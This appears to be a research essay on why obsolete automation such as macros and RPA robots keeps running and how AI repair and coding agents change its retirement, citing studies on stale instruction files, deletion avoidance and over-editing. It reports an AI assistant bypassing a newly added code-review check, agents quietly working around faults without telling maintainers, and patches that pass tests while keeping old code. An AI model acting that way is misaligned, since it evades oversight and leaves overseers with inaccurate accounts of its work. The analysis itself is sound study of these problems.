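AI might now replace the colleague who understands the macro. If an agent can read the macro and explain it in a minute, the finance team may not need anyone to know how it works. The accounting case gives this idea some support, because when the firm needed to understand its missing depreciation, it paid the vendor's consultants to explain it, and they solved the problem. An agent could make this kind of help much cheaper.

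But the firm called the consultants only after clients and the tax office had noticed the errors. Until the program was gone, the firm's accountants hadn't known what to ask for. With the macro, somebody could avoid this by asking an agent to list everything the code does, including the steps nobody remembers. That would probably reveal the missing subsidiary. It wouldn't necessarily reveal why the subsidiary was missing, and it wouldn't reveal that a clerk uses the list's arrival as a signal, because neither fact is in the code.

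An agent could also give a plausible reason that is wrong. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues thought a confident invention was worse than the AI admitting it didn't know. Storey warns against letting AI write all the explanations, because a team can end up with complete documentation that nobody on the team has thought about. A manager looking at that documentation would have trouble telling whether the team understood the automation.

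### Do AI explanations leave lasting understanding?

None of these studies answers this question directly, because none gave people AI explanations and retested them months later. Oertel and colleagues tested participants within the session, and the review collected opinions. One writer in the review thought AI explanations were a useful starting point but couldn't replace a team's own judgement. Tavantzis and colleagues agreed that reading an explanation may teach people less than doing the work.

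The accounting program's explanations went mostly unread for seven years, so making explanations available isn't enough, but we can learn little from this about what happens when people read them. The accountants did learn from the old program's manual later, when they needed it, but they were also recalculating real clients' figures at the time. One of them said that checking tax reports in Excel was "painstaking" but made the whole process clearer, so we can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of practice.

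Some older research suggests that people's expectations affect how much they learn while using an aid. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, on leaving mental work to an outside aid. Using the aid improved people's immediate performance but made them do worse on a memory test they hadn't expected. When the researchers told people about the test in advance and made them use the aid, the harm almost disappeared. If this applies to AI explanations, a developer who knows she will have to maintain a workflow alone might learn a good deal from them, while one who expects the agent to be there next time probably won't.

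Retiring automation may not require lasting understanding. The person who switches off a macro needs to understand it only for the few weeks the job takes, and a correct explanation from an AI could be enough. Such an explanation helps less with noticing that the macro is obsolete, because someone has to know roughly what it is for before they would think to ask.

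## What changes when AI repairs automation that would have broken?

No one at the company will ask an AI to explain the macro until something draws their attention to it, often a retirement trigger such as a breakdown. If an AI agent repairs the macro whenever it fails, people may never hear about its breakdowns.

### Four events that force a decision

Somebody is more likely to question the obsolete macro after one of four events.

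| Trigger | Why it can force a decision | What a repair agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| The macro breaks | Somebody must spend time on it or do without the list | The agent may fix it before users notice |
| The last person who can fix it leaves | The next failure may be permanent | The agent can make repairs without that person |
| A vendor withdraws the platform | The macro must move or stop by a certain date | The agent might rewrite it for another platform |
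| A bill arrives | Somebody has to justify paying it | The agent saves repair time but adds charges of its own |

None of these is certain to lead to a decision. A colleague who can restart the macro in five minutes will probably just restart it. If the analyst's successor needs two days to find the fault, he has a good reason to ask the three teams whether they still read the list. Breakdowns are therefore most likely to prompt a decision when repairs take a long time, and AI could make repairs much faster.

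### Robots that fail when a screen changes

RPA illustrates these triggers because its robots break easily. They navigate a program by surface details such as window titles. According to *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a newer approach to desktop automation, reordering buttons or relabeling a menu can break a robot without warning, so people often have to step in.

Repairs can take a lot of time. A study cited in *Robotic Process Automation* (2020), a literature review, found that robots are cheap to introduce but can be costly and tedious to maintain. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) reports that organizations with many robots very often spend more time on maintenance than on automating other processes. One organization with more than a thousand robots had staff in a control room watching them day and night. A Dutch bank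 arranged for software suppliers to give it two months' notice of changes, but this wasn't always possible, especially for outside websites.

In *Rolling Back to Manual Work*, Modliński, Kedziora and colleagues (2022) interviewed managers with experience of RPA and found that some companies had withdrawn robots and given the tasks back to people. They identified four kinds of reason: too much enthusiasm for RPA at the start, low awareness and fear of robots, legal or supply changes, and faults in the code. Automatic repair might have saved the robots with faulty code, but a change in the law could still have forced a company to decide whether to keep its robot. The study was exploratory and concerned tasks that people still needed to do, so it shows that faults can end a robot's use, but not how often they end the automation of obsolete work.

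UiPath, which sells RPA software, now offers a tool called Healing Agent that repairs automations automatically. A UiPath robot finds a button on the screen through a "selector", a stored description of the button's properties. UiPath's *Use cases for Healing Agent* explains that when the screen changes and the selector no longer matches, the tool generates a new one, validates it and repeats the failed step. It can also close a pop-up that is in the way or wait for a page to load.

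UiPath's *What is Healing Agent?* describes a tool that can either recommend a repair or make it itself. Somebody has to read a recommendation, which gives them a chance to ask whether the robot is worth repairing. If the tool makes the repair itself, the robot keeps running.

UiPath (2025) claims in release notes that self-repair lowers the overall cost of owning automation. This is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible, because a repair that nobody notices saves trouble when people need the robot's work. The business units that relied on the failing macro in Murphy's account would have welcomed such a tool.

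Frequent robot failures can also remind a company of faults in the underlying systems. Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved with robotic process automation at a Fortune 500 company and checked their findings with its external auditors and others, according to Accounting Today's *Researchers identify key robotic process automation challenges*. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* reports that they found companies often used robots as a "Band-Aid" for such faults. If the robot repairs itself, the company has one less reason to fix those systems.

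### How repair could keep obsolete automation running

Applied to the macro, the argument has five steps.

1. The new accounting system makes the macro obsolete, but the macro keeps running.
2. Someone renames a column in the sales system, and the macro fails.
3. Without an agent, the analyst's successor has to find the fault. He may first ask the three teams whether they still need the list.
4. With an agent, the macro is working again within minutes and the list arrives as usual, so he has no reason to ask.
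5. If he later leaves the company, the agent continues to make the repairs.

The first two triggers are now gone, and the macro keeps running even though nobody decided that it should. This is an inference from how the triggers work. To test it, researchers would have to follow similar workflows with and without repair agents for several years and compare how many in each group were retired.

How much difference the agent makes depends on how often a breakdown would have led to a decision. If breakdowns and other triggers happen at random but at steady rates, the average number of years before somebody asks whether the macro is still needed is

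1 / (b × q × (1 − a) + w).

Here b is the number of breakdowns a year, q is the chance that someone who notices a breakdown asks the question, and a is the share of breakdowns the agent repairs without anyone noticing. The number of times a year that something else, such as the withdrawal of a platform, forces someone to ask the question is w.

Suppose the macro breaks once a year, one breakdown in five leads somebody to question it, and some other event does so once in ten years. Without an agent, the average wait before somebody questions the macro is 1 / 0.3 years, or three years and four months. If an agent repairs 95% of the breakdowns unnoticed, the wait rises to about nine years. If breakdowns never lead anyone to question the macro, q is zero and the wait is ten years with or without the agent. The argument therefore holds only if breakdowns sometimes make people reconsider, as they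 apparently did at some of the companies that withdrew robots.

The agent also affects whether retirement is worth the effort. Suppose it cuts the four teams' upkeep from 24 hours a year to 8. The company would then need ten years instead of 40 months to recover the 80 hours it would expect to spend on retirement, so leaving the macro alone may be sensible.

Repairs don't reduce the chance, however, that someone steals the macro's stored password. If that risk still carries an expected loss of 50 hours a year, retiring the macro will save as much time as it takes within about 17 months, even with the agent making repairs. The agent has reduced the loss that the teams notice, but the larger expected loss from password theft remains.

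### What agents did with outdated instructions

The closest evidence on whether people hear about such repairs comes from programming. Many software projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, with details such as the command for running the tests. The agent receives this file at the start of every session. If programmers move the tests and forget to update the file, the agent gets a wrong instruction each time.

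*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and gave agents 22 bug-fixing tasks with the instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. Two Claude models repeated each task five to seven times under each condition, making 732 runs in total. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent used the outdated location.

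| Type of instruction | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

No task required the code in the last row, which probably explains why no agent looked for it in the wrong place. After the procedure was removed, agents sometimes guessed the old location from how the project was organized.

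The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the instruction file contained. In the 133 runs where they followed an outdated instruction, they reached the right location in 130, typically two actions after the first mistake. They mentioned the instruction file before following it in only two of those 133 runs. Their final reports identified the mismatch in 21 runs but never recommended correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have started with the same wrong instruction.

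Some of the failures also looked like successes. The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had passed its output through a second program, which finished normally, so the computer reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

The extra work was small. Sonnet took an average of 7.8 actions per task with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear increase in the other cases, and they treat even this result as exploratory. They liken the problem to technical debt because the agent does the extra work each time, but only the maintainer can make the one-line correction that would end it.

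This separation could matter more than the amount of work. The most common reason developers gave Xavier and colleagues for fixing technical debt was the extra work it caused. A maintainer whose agent does that work has less reason to fix the debt and may not know it exists.

The agents' task was to fix a bug, and it didn't include maintaining documentation. Claude Haiku 5.5, the other model, pointed out various outdated parts of one file in 22 of its 120 runs on that project, and often explained that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. It might have corrected them if someone had asked. Sonnet reported the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the request named the faulty function, and in none of the 20 where the request was vague. It usually came across the problem while checking its repair when the request named the function, and while reproducing the bug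 when the request was vague.

The experiment therefore shows what two models from one developer did by default on small bugs in three projects. It supports the fourth step of the argument, that people may not hear about a problem the agent has worked around. It doesn't show whether those people would have retired any automation if told.

### Handing the bugs back to AI

The fifth step assumes that an organization can keep software running without anyone who understands it. Some professional programmers already work this way. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who were building AI agents for software engineering, and surveyed 80 others who do similar work. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees used such agents in their own jobs.

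One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Others described keeping code that worked and leaving understanding it for later. One of them said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt they had no choice but to keep moving. Lyu and colleagues call this "comprehension debt", which is close to cognitive debt but refers to cases where a team knows it is putting off understanding.

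When such code failed, some developers gave the bug back to an AI. One interviewee described asking the AI to analyse and fix the problem, then testing the result. Lyu and colleagues point out that this lets maintenance continue without anyone learning how the code works, and makes the team more dependent on AI.

In their survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices. The others ranged from 65.8% to 83.8%. These figures measure opinions on a five-point scale from "very ineffective" to "essential", not how many bugs AI fixed or whether teams using it had fewer failures. The respondents build these agents, so they may be more optimistic than other programmers.

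A somewhat more popular idea, with 67.1%, was to preserve the specification, the tests and the tools rather than the code, and have an AI write the program again when necessary. This could help with retirement, because the team would need a record of what the program is for. It could also weaken the third trigger in the table. The interviewee who proposed the idea imagined regenerating software with the newest libraries, so a team would not have to stop using the program when a vendor withdraws an old library.

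### The agent has debts of its own

A company that adds an agent to repair the macro has to look after the agent too. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) defines agentic technical debt as the liability that builds up when people assemble, change or govern an agent using shortcuts that make it harder to change, test, explain or control later.

This debt can exist even if all the code is tidy. The agent's prompt (its written instructions) might include an unexplained rule to ignore errors from one subsidiary. Its memory might contain a column name that is two years out of date. An undocumented tool might let it change ledger records that it only needs to read. Anyone who retires the macro would have to find and remove these things too, or the agent could keep its access to the ledger after the macro is gone.

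Hydari and colleagues score each part of the debt from 0 to 1 and model how it changes from one period to the next:

next debt = (1 − φR) × current debt + αXQ(1 − G) + ζVE.

R is the effort people put into reducing the debt. X is the pressure to make changes, Q is the share of changes made through shortcuts, and G is the quality of governance. V is how much the outside platform changes, and E is how exposed the workflow is to those changes. The Greek letters set the size of each effect, and the model keeps the result between 0 and 1.

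If nobody is responsible for the agent, R is probably zero, so the debt can't fall, and it grows whenever somebody adds a quick patch or the platform changes. The formula helps organize an argument, but a company would have to estimate every number in it to measure the debt.

Hydari and colleagues distinguish this debt from what they call the "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of running a system whose behaviour varies between runs. The tax includes monitoring, retries, human review and charges for using the model. A company would pay some of it even if the agent had no debt.

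These charges might bring back the fourth trigger. If the finance team received a monthly bill for repairs to a list it no longer reads, somebody would probably object. But if the IT department pays one bill for all the company's agents, the macro's share could be too small for anyone to notice.

### When the developer withdraws the model

AI also creates a new reason to retire automation. Developers withdraw old models, and a workflow that uses a withdrawn model stops working unless it is moved to another model before the end date. Hydari and colleagues list retesting after a change of model or vendor among the recurring costs of running an agent.

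The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had found that a new model could make an agent better or worse even when its builders changed nothing else. Rules they had written to make up for an old model's weaknesses could become unnecessary or hold a stronger model back. Someone who has to review those rules might well ask whether the workflow is still worth keeping. But a developer can also update a model without withdrawing it, and then the agent's behaviour may change without a deadline that forces anyone to review the workflow.

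Withdrawing the model would stop the repair agent but not the macro. If nobody chose a new model, the list would keep arriving until the next time a column was renamed. People would then notice the failure, so the withdrawal would have restored the breakdown trigger.

Suppose instead that the company retests its agents once a year because of such withdrawals, and that one retest in ten leads somebody to ask whether the macro is still needed. This adds 0.1 to the rate in the earlier calculation and cuts the average wait from about nine years to four years and nine months.

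Agents might handle this change too. An agent could switch the repair agent to the new model, have it repair a copy of the macro with a deliberately renamed column, and compare the resulting list with an old one. If the two matched, the agent could approve the change by itself, and the wait would go back to nine years. This test checks whether the repair agent still works, so an obsolete macro can pass it every time.

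Such a test is easy because the right answer is already known. Many workflows have no known right answer, such as one in which an AI decides each month which customers to chase for payment. Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good, and one had seen the same model and setup get different scores on two runs. When a model is withdrawn, someone is therefore more likely to revisit a workflow that relies on an AI's judgement than a macro that an AI only repairs.

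### Gradual disempowerment

In a much broader argument about the loss of human involvement, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over more of the work, that need weakens, and people could gradually lose influence over these systems without any AI seizing power.

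When a person had to repair the macro, that person could decide it wasn't worth the trouble, and the list would stop. A repair agent keeps the macro running without anyone having to make that decision. A manager can still switch it off at any time, but no failure will prompt her to consider it.

An obsolete macro is weak evidence about whole economies, where voters, customers and courts have other ways to exert influence. A company could also make up for the missing breakdowns by reviewing its automation every year. But the two arguments are alike in that neither requires the AI to have aims of its own. An agent with no tendency to protect the macro would still keep it running if it were told to fix each error.

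## Can AI agents do the documenting, testing and removing?

If an agent can repair the macro, the company can also ask an agent to retire it. Agents can already do much of the programming this involves, especially when somebody has identified exactly what to remove. They are less reliable at deciding how much to remove, and they sometimes leave old code in place even when their changes pass every test. Nearly all the evidence comes from professional software, not office macros.

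### How Google clears out old experiments

Google constantly runs thousands of experiments on its products. For each one, programmers add a switch called a flag to the code, and the flag's value determines which instructions the program follows. When the experiment ends, some of those instructions no longer have a purpose, but the flag and the code around it often stay. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google uses a language model to remove old flags and the leftover code in five steps.

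1. Find everywhere the code uses the flag.
2. Delete those references.
3. Simplify any conditions that depended on the flag.
4. Delete code that can no longer run.
5. Update the tests, which often means deleting some of them.

Ordinary search software does most of the first step. It can miss tests in which programmers gave the flag a slightly different name, so the model reads the tests and marks the flags that match. The model then receives the flag's final value and makes the deletions. Automatic checks confirm that the flag is gone, the program still builds and the tests pass. Engineers review the result as they would a colleague's code, and sometimes have to finish the job themselves when one test covers several flags.

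Nikolov and colleagues give no success rate for this work. They say the model's changes to the main code are of high quality, but they are describing their own employer's tool. They report that about 87% of the AI-written code went into use unchanged in a different job, moving old tests to a newer testing library. That project covered 5,359 files in three months, and the team limited weekly changes to avoid overwhelming the reviewers.

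Automatic deletion doesn't require a language model. Google already had a conventional tool for removing flags from C++ programs, although it missed some cases.

Google could also easily tell which flags were obsolete. A central system tracks every flag and lists those whose value hasn't changed for a long time. The finance team has no such system for its macros. Even if it did, the analyst's macro wouldn't look stale, because it produces a different list every month whether or not anyone reads it.

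Software that looks for "dead code" wouldn't find the macro either, because the macro runs every month and produces a list. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find code that never runs or doesn't affect the program's results. Its F1 score, which combines how much dead code it found with how often its warnings were right, was above 94%. The researchers tested it on programming-contest entries and had inserted the unreachable code themselves, so it might do worse on ordinary business software. Even if it did as well there, somebody would have to ask the three teams whether the macro's list is still worth producing.

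### When the agent has to decide how much to remove

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*. They studied the removal of logging code, the instructions that make a program record what it does. In one of their examples, a program had a setting that was supposed to stop it recording users' requests, but two lines of code recorded them regardless. A developer deleted those two lines and left the rest of the logging alone.

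The researchers collected 387 removals that developers had made in open-source projects. They gave each agent the original file and a description of the change's purpose. In the description, they told it that at least one piece of logging code had to be removed, but not which one or how many. The table shows the range of results across eight combinations of agent and model.

| Result | Share of tasks |
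|---|---|
| The agent returned valid code | 95.6–100% |
| It left logging code that the developers had removed | 39.3–54.0% |
| It removed logging code that the developers had kept | 49.9–64.9% |
| It removed the same logging code as the developers and changed nothing unrelated | 11.1–19.6% |

"Valid" here means only that the file was present and followed the rules of the programming language. Yuan and colleagues also point out that an agent's change could differ from the developers' and still be good. Even so, agents often removed too little or too much by the developers' standards.

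Agents matched the developers least often, in 5.9% of cases, when the logging had to be replaced with something else, such as a different way of reporting errors. Retiring the macro would raise a similar problem if one of the three teams still needed part of its list.

When the researchers gave two of the agents the developers' own messages and discussions about the change, the share of matching results rose from 11.1% to 22.2% for one agent and from 19.6% to 28.2% for the other. Some of those messages may simply have named the code to delete, but the result still suggests that the reasons Storey wants programmers to write down, which the analyst did not record, could help an agent remove their code years later.

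### Deletion avoidance

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studies "deletion avoidance", the tendency of language models to leave in place code that an edit should remove. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent tries to solve each problem by writing a patch, a set of changes to the code, and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. The developers' own patches are available for comparison.

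The researchers looked at 197 problems that five models had all solved and for which the developers had deleted some code. For each problem, they calculated

deletion recall = lines deleted by both the model and the developers / lines deleted by the developers.

Average recall, the share of the developers' deletions that a model also made, ranged from 65.2% to 71.7% depending on the model. Median recall was 100% for every model, so each model made all of the developers' deletions on at least half the problems. The low averages come from large omissions on a minority of problems.

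The models usually found the right file. Of the lines that the developers had deleted, more than 92% were in files that the models also edited, and 68.1% to 74.4% were in the parts of those files that the models edited. But the models deleted only 44.6% to 51.6% of the lines. These last figures are lower than the average recall because problems with many deletions count more toward them.

Models often worked around old code instead of removing it. Across a larger set of 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 29.0% kept the logic the developers had removed and added a condition or bypass to avoid it. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this "Guard-and-Go". They used another language model to classify the patches, so the exact share is uncertain. About 61% of these patches were larger than the developers' own.

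A problem can have more than one correct solution, so keeping a line that the developers deleted isn't always a mistake. The researchers therefore took 34 problems that involved a lot of deletion and added a check that failed if a particular piece of old code was still there. Of 136 attempts by four newer models, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the new check. A third of the patches that passed the original tests had kept the old code.

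The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary problems, because the researchers chose problems with heavy deletion and left out 24 in which an existing test already covered the code they wanted to check. The result shows that tests can miss leftover code, but not how often they do so in everyday work.

Fixing a bug also involves finding the cause and writing new code, so Ebrahimi and colleagues built a separate benchmark, CanItDelete, in which the model only has to delete. Each of its 200 tasks gives the model a whole file and a short request. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 79.0% of the tasks, the most of the 12 models, and the weakest model completed 18.0%. Models would presumably do better on simpler requests, because the researchers chose the hardest tasks from about 79,000 real edits, and each required deletions in at least three places.

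Explicitly telling the models to delete the code and not work around it changed success rates by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped more. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 74.0% to 80.5%, and its remaining failures came mostly from deleting too much or adding code. Opus 4.8 reached 97.7% on the 173 tasks for which it had returned usable answers throughout.

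Retiring the whole macro is simpler than these tasks in one way, because the agent removes the entire file and doesn't have to separate old code from good code within it. The agent still has to find everything else that depends on the macro, such as another team's workbook, and nobody can give it a complete list.

### Why ordinary tests miss leftover code

Most software tests check what a program does, not what its code contains. Suppose the finance team wants the macro to stop skipping one subsidiary's invoices. A developer might delete the rule that skips them, while an agent might keep the rule and add an exception for invoices dated 2026. If the team tests the macro with a 2026 invoice, both versions pass, but the agent's version still skips the subsidiary's older invoices.

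In the most common form of Guard-and-Go, the added condition handled the reported case and the old code continued to handle everything else. In less common forms, the old code could no longer run, so testing the program's behaviour couldn't detect it.

Leftover code may do no harm for years, but anyone who changes the macro has to read it and work out whether it matters. A later change could also bring it back into use, as happened with Power Peg at Knight Capital. A team can add a check that fails while the old code remains, as the researchers did, but somebody first has to decide which code to remove.

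### Can models learn to delete?

Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that models avoid deletion partly because they get too little practice at it in training. Models also learn from text and code written by people, who may overlook that something could be removed. If Guard-and-Go patches pass the tests, training a model to pass those tests won't teach it to stop producing them.

To test a remedy, the researchers trained two versions of a small model, one on its usual training data and the other on the same data plus 12,821 examples of deletion, which made up about 0.7% of the total.

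| Result | Usual training | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete tasks completed | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Tasks in which required deletions were incomplete | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| Tasks in which the model deleted too much | 10.6% | 16.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified problems solved | 25.4% | 30.7% |

The extra training made the model leave less old code behind and fix bugs better, but the model also deleted code it should have kept more often. For the finance team, deleting too much could be the worse mistake, because an unnecessary line in the macro wastes a little reading time, while a missing one could make the list wrong. The experiment involved one small model that still failed most of the deletion tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method would help the best models.

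### Do agents leave more unnecessary code than people?

The conclusion of *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) seems to contradict the deletion results. The researchers divided each of 7,660 successful patches by 18 models into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed without a block, they counted it as unnecessary. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

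On SWE-bench Verified, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary on average, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unnecessary code than developers did, three left more, and four showed no clear difference. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, no model was clearly better than the developers.

This can be true even if agents avoid deletion, because Goel and colleagues graded only the lines that a patch changed, while Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for lines that agents should have deleted but didn't. Suppose ten obsolete lines cause a fault, and an agent adds one line that bypasses them. The test fails without the new line, so by Goel's method the whole patch is necessary. But the agent deleted none of the ten lines, so its deletion recall is zero.

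Goel's method can also count a useful clean-up as unnecessary. If a developer deletes obsolete lines that no test covers, the tests still pass when somebody puts the lines back. This may have lowered the developers' scores, since they seem to delete more than agents do.

The comparison with developers also depends on what counts as necessary. The researchers had a language model write extra checks to see whether undoing a block changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests had missed. When they counted a block as necessary if undoing it caused any change in behaviour, 14 models did better than developers. When they counted only changes that matched the developers' version, 12 models did worse and none did better. The stricter standard favours the developers because it uses their own patches to define correct behaviour.

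Goel and colleagues then tried to remove the unnecessary code automatically. When they asked models to review their own patches, the models found only 35.5% of it. Another method, undoing blocks when the available tests still passed without them, removed 67.3%. But more than half of what this method removed was necessary, and about one in nine of the resulting patches no longer solved the problem. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of the agent they used.

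### Tests and documentation

The same study found better results for testing. Agents changed a median of 2.33 times as many lines as developers, but much of the extra material on SWE-bench Verified was tests and documentation. To check whether the tests were useful, the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the repaired programs. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests.

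An agent could probably write useful tests for the macro too, once somebody told it what the list should contain. It could also describe what the code does, but the analyst would have to give her reasons before she left.

Tests and documentation would also be easier to require if they took less time. In the first worked example, they took the analyst 30 hours and left her 2 hours worse off than if she had never built the macro. If an agent cut this to 3 hours, she would finish 25 hours ahead, compared with 28 if she skipped them. She would still have a small selfish reason to skip them, but her employer could require them without discouraging her from building the macro. If the agent's work saved other people the same 80 hours of upkeep, the organization would finish 225 hours ahead (the analyst's 25 plus the other teams' 200), compared with 198 if she wrote the tests and documentation herself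 and 148 if nobody did.

### What cheaper removal changes

Suppose an agent also reduces the work of retiring the macro from 60 hours to 10, but the chance of a 400-hour disruption stays at 5%. That risk adds an expected 20 hours.

| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work of retirement | 60 hours | 10 hours |
| Expected disruption | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Organization breaks even | 40 months | 15 months |
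| Team that does the work breaks even | 13 years 4 months | 5 years |

The agent has reduced the work of retiring the macro, so the organization now has a much stronger reason to do it. But three quarters of the saving still goes to other teams, so the finance team has to wait five years to recover its time, and its manager may expect to leave in three or four.

Two thirds of the remaining 30 hours come from the risk of disruption. If the organization agreed to absorb that risk, the team would break even in 20 months. If it didn't, and the manager's fear of blame added 50 hours as in the earlier example, breaking even would again take 13 years and 4 months, as if the agent had saved no work.

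The risk might not stay at 5%. An agent could lower it by searching every workbook on the shared drive and finding uses of the list that a person would miss, or raise it by removing something that people still need. If the chance of disruption rose to 17.5%, the expected disruption would be 70 hours and the total would be back to 80 hours, so the organization would gain nothing from the quicker removal.

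AI can also reduce the work of keeping the macro. If a repair agent cuts the four teams' upkeep from 24 hours a year to 8, as in the earlier example, the organization would need 45 months to recover the 30 hours, slightly longer than the 40 months it needed before it had any agents. If the expected loss of 50 hours a year from the stored password is included, it would recover them in a little over six months.

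### Cheaper code still needs checking

AI also makes automation faster to build. If the analyst needs 20 hours to write a macro, she won't bother with one that saves her 15 minutes a month for a year. If an agent can help her write it in 2 hours, she saves an hour overall.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading program that Weber built with an AI assistant, writing none of the code by hand. The first version took three working days and graded a real class's exam. She later used the same process to build a second program, which is also in use.

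Weber and colleagues conclude that the limit on the work had become checking whether the program was correct and did what people needed, rather than writing code. Four features passed every test and then failed in use. In a more serious case, changes to one exam appeared in another, and several hundred tests missed the fault before a person noticed it on the screen. A report for students met its written requirements but gave them checkboxes when they needed readable feedback.

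The assistant also needed supervision. On the fifth day, Weber added a step to check changes before they entered the main version of the code, and the assistant bypassed it the same day. She then blocked the assistant from changing the main version directly. A company would need similar limits on an agent with permission to delete files.

This is one developer's account of her own project. Unusually, she was also the program's user and an expert in its subject, so she could judge each result immediately. The finance team would have to ask three other teams, and each would need time to find out who still used the list.

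If AI speeds up both building and removal, a company can still end up with more macros. When the total number running is steady, it equals the number built each year multiplied by the average years each one runs. A company that builds 20 a year and keeps each for five years has 100. If AI triples building to 60 a year and cuts the average life to three years, the company will eventually have 180.

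Somebody also has to ask whether people still need each macro. If checking one macro takes an hour a year from each of three teams, checking 100 takes 300 hours a year and checking 180 takes 540. An agent could send the questions and collect the answers, but the teams would still have to decide what they need.

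## Which practices get automation switched off?

Even if an agent does most of the programming, the finance team still does the work of retiring the macro while other teams get most of the saving, and nobody is required to ask whether the macro is still needed. Some organizations have tried to change these conditions, using practices that each address a different part of the problem.

| Practice | What it changes | Evidence |
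|---|---|---|
| Deadline with a staffed removal team | Who does the work | One company's experience |
| Money set aside at the start | Who pays, and when | A comparison with nuclear power |
| Planned outages | The risk of a hidden user | One company's experience |
| Automatic removal of unused code and data | Who has to act first | Counts of deletions at three large companies |
| Expiry unless renewed | What happens if nobody decides | Product rules, without results |
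| Named successor | Who is responsible | Product rules and a survey of current practice |

Automatic removal is the only practice with measured results, and those results are counts of deletions. A comparison of similar teams with and without the practice would be stronger evidence.

### Deadlines, and somebody to do the work

Google's engineers distinguish between advisory and compulsory deprecation. In advisory deprecation, a team announces that a system is obsolete and hopes its users will move, but sets no deadline. In compulsory deprecation, the team sets a date after which anything that still depends on the old system will stop working.

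The finance team could add a line to the top of the macro's list telling readers to use the new accounting system. At Google, advisory warnings like this rarely got existing users to move. They worked better when the new system was a dramatic improvement and people could switch by themselves, but some users still kept using the old one.

People also stop reading warnings when they get too many. Google's engineers recommend that a warning include an action people can take and arrive when they can take it. An employee who sees the warning while writing a formula that reads the macro's list can easily choose another source. If she gets the same message by email every month, she will probably start deleting it.

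A compulsory deadline needs enforcement and staff. The team running the deprecation must be allowed to break the systems of users who ignore repeated warnings, or those users will put their own projects first. Without staff to help them move, users have to do the work just to keep their own services running, which Google's engineers call an "unfunded mandate". The engineers recommend a specialist team that moves users off the old system and stays until it is gone.

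A specialist team would take over the 60 hours of work on the macro that the finance team has no reason to do. It might also get faster with practice. If it needed only 30 hours for a macro like one it had retired before, the total, including 20 hours of expected disruption, would fall from 80 hours to 50, and the company would break even in 25 months instead of 40.

The team also has to keep new users off the old system while it moves existing ones. Google's programming tools keep a list of the programs allowed to use an obsolete system, and other software removes each program from the list once it has moved. Google's engineers recommend celebrating intermediate steps, such as deleting a major component, to give the team some credit.

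Deadlines can still fail. If the last remaining user is a system that the whole organization needs, few managers will break that system to meet a deadline. Google's engineers give no figures on how often their deadlines held. The MS-DOS case offers some outside support for deadlines, since LargStrict set its clients a strict one and finished before LargLenient, but the two firms differed in other ways too.

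### Setting money aside at the start

Google's engineers compare software with nuclear power stations. A station's designers have to plan for its decommissioning and may set aside money for it. The station earns money only while it runs and is dismantled later, so without a fund, the bill could go to people who had received little of the income.

A company could apply the same idea to macros, but it would have to be careful about whom it required to contribute. The analyst in the first worked example finished 28 hours ahead. If she had to contribute all 60 hours of retirement work in advance, she would end up 32 hours behind and wouldn't build the macro.

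Pooling the contributions would help, because many macros don't last long enough to need retiring. If one in five does last that long, an average of 12 hours per macro would cover the work. The analyst would then finish 16 hours ahead and still have a reason to build. The company could also collect the hours from the teams that use the list. If the finance team and the three other teams each contributed an hour a month, they would have the full 60 hours after 15 months.

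A company can't save working hours for later, so it would need a central budget for removal, and a manager short of money might spend that budget on something else. Unlike a nuclear operator with a closed station, a company can also walk away from an obsolete macro and leave it running for years.

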